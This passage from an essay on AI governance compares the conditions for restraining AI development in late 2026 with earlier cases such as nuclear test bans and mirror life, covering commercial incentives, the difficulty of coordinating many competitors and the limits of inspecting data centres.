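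Another bias works in the opposite direction, because a race that destroyed humanity would leave no historians and every record we have is of a race that humanity survived. Maas mentions this effect, which researchers call an anthropic shadow. It makes the absence of catastrophe in the nuclear race so far weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

### How AI compares

The next table sets AI in late 2026 beside the earlier case in which each condition was most favourable.

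| Condition | Most favourable earlier case | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest prize | Mirror life | Very large, with profits along the way |
| Leaders who hold the story | Gorbachev | Several executives say they do; Trump also wants to stay ahead |
| Rivals who share it | Reagan and Gorbachev, 1985 | Trump and Xi both speak of safeguards, but no published terms |
| Affordable verification | Tests in the open air | Outside reviews at some companies, no inspections between states |
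| Harm people can picture | Strontium-90 in milk | A break-in by AI agents, lost jobs, harm to children |
| Ready proposal | Limited test ban | Bills on testing and reporting, no agreed text for a joint slowdown |
| Insiders across borders | Velikhov | Researchers meet, but none is known to have his influence |
| Number of competitors | Two | At least nine companies in three countries |

The cases differ most in commercial value. Maas finds that developers gave up technologies more easily when the path was long, the payoff uncertain and nothing could be sold along the way. AI companies sell each model while they build the next one. By contrast, nobody has yet made mirror bacteria or earned money from them.

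Korzekwa expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture the value of nuclear power or geoengineering. In 2023 he estimated annual investment in AI at around $100 billion, and American companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres alone. AI also has a large body of research and many careers depend on it, so the subject is hard to treat as taboo.

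Having more competitors makes an agreement harder, even if most of them want one. If two competitors are each 90% likely to keep to a pause, and they decide independently, both will keep to it 81% of the time. With nine competitors, all of them will keep to it only 39% of the time. Real competitors watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. One laboratory's decision to stop could encourage the others to stop or tempt them to pull ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Mistral also answer to different governments. A treaty between the United States and China would cover most of them, but a company that wanted to carry on could still do so from a third country.

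AI development is also hard to inspect. Inspectors can recognize a nuclear power station early in its construction, but Korzekwa points out that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. If the most capable systems continue to need very large facilities, governments will at least know where to look. Freely downloadable models weaken that advantage, because people can modify and run them elsewhere.

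AI has one advantage over most earlier cases, which is that many of the people building it say publicly that it is dangerous. The missile designers of the 1950s had no counterpart to "Pacing the Frontier". Public concern about AI is also high, though it may not influence Congress in the way campaigners want. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that social media discussion of AI and the economy influenced what Congress paid attention to, but discussion of AI ethics did not. Concerns about jobs and electricity bills may therefore influence legislators more than the risk of extinction.

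Signé describes research that calls the largest technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs", because these firms can draw attention to one problem over another, offer their own products as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. No group in the nuclear cases had quite that combination, although the US Air Force came close when its estimates of Soviet missiles supported its own budget.

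Partial success may also help less with AI than it did with earlier technologies. Halving the number of nuclear power stations roughly halves the waste, and each cancelled atmospheric test meant less fallout. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. In that case, a pause by eight of nine companies would lower the risk only as far as it delayed the ninth.
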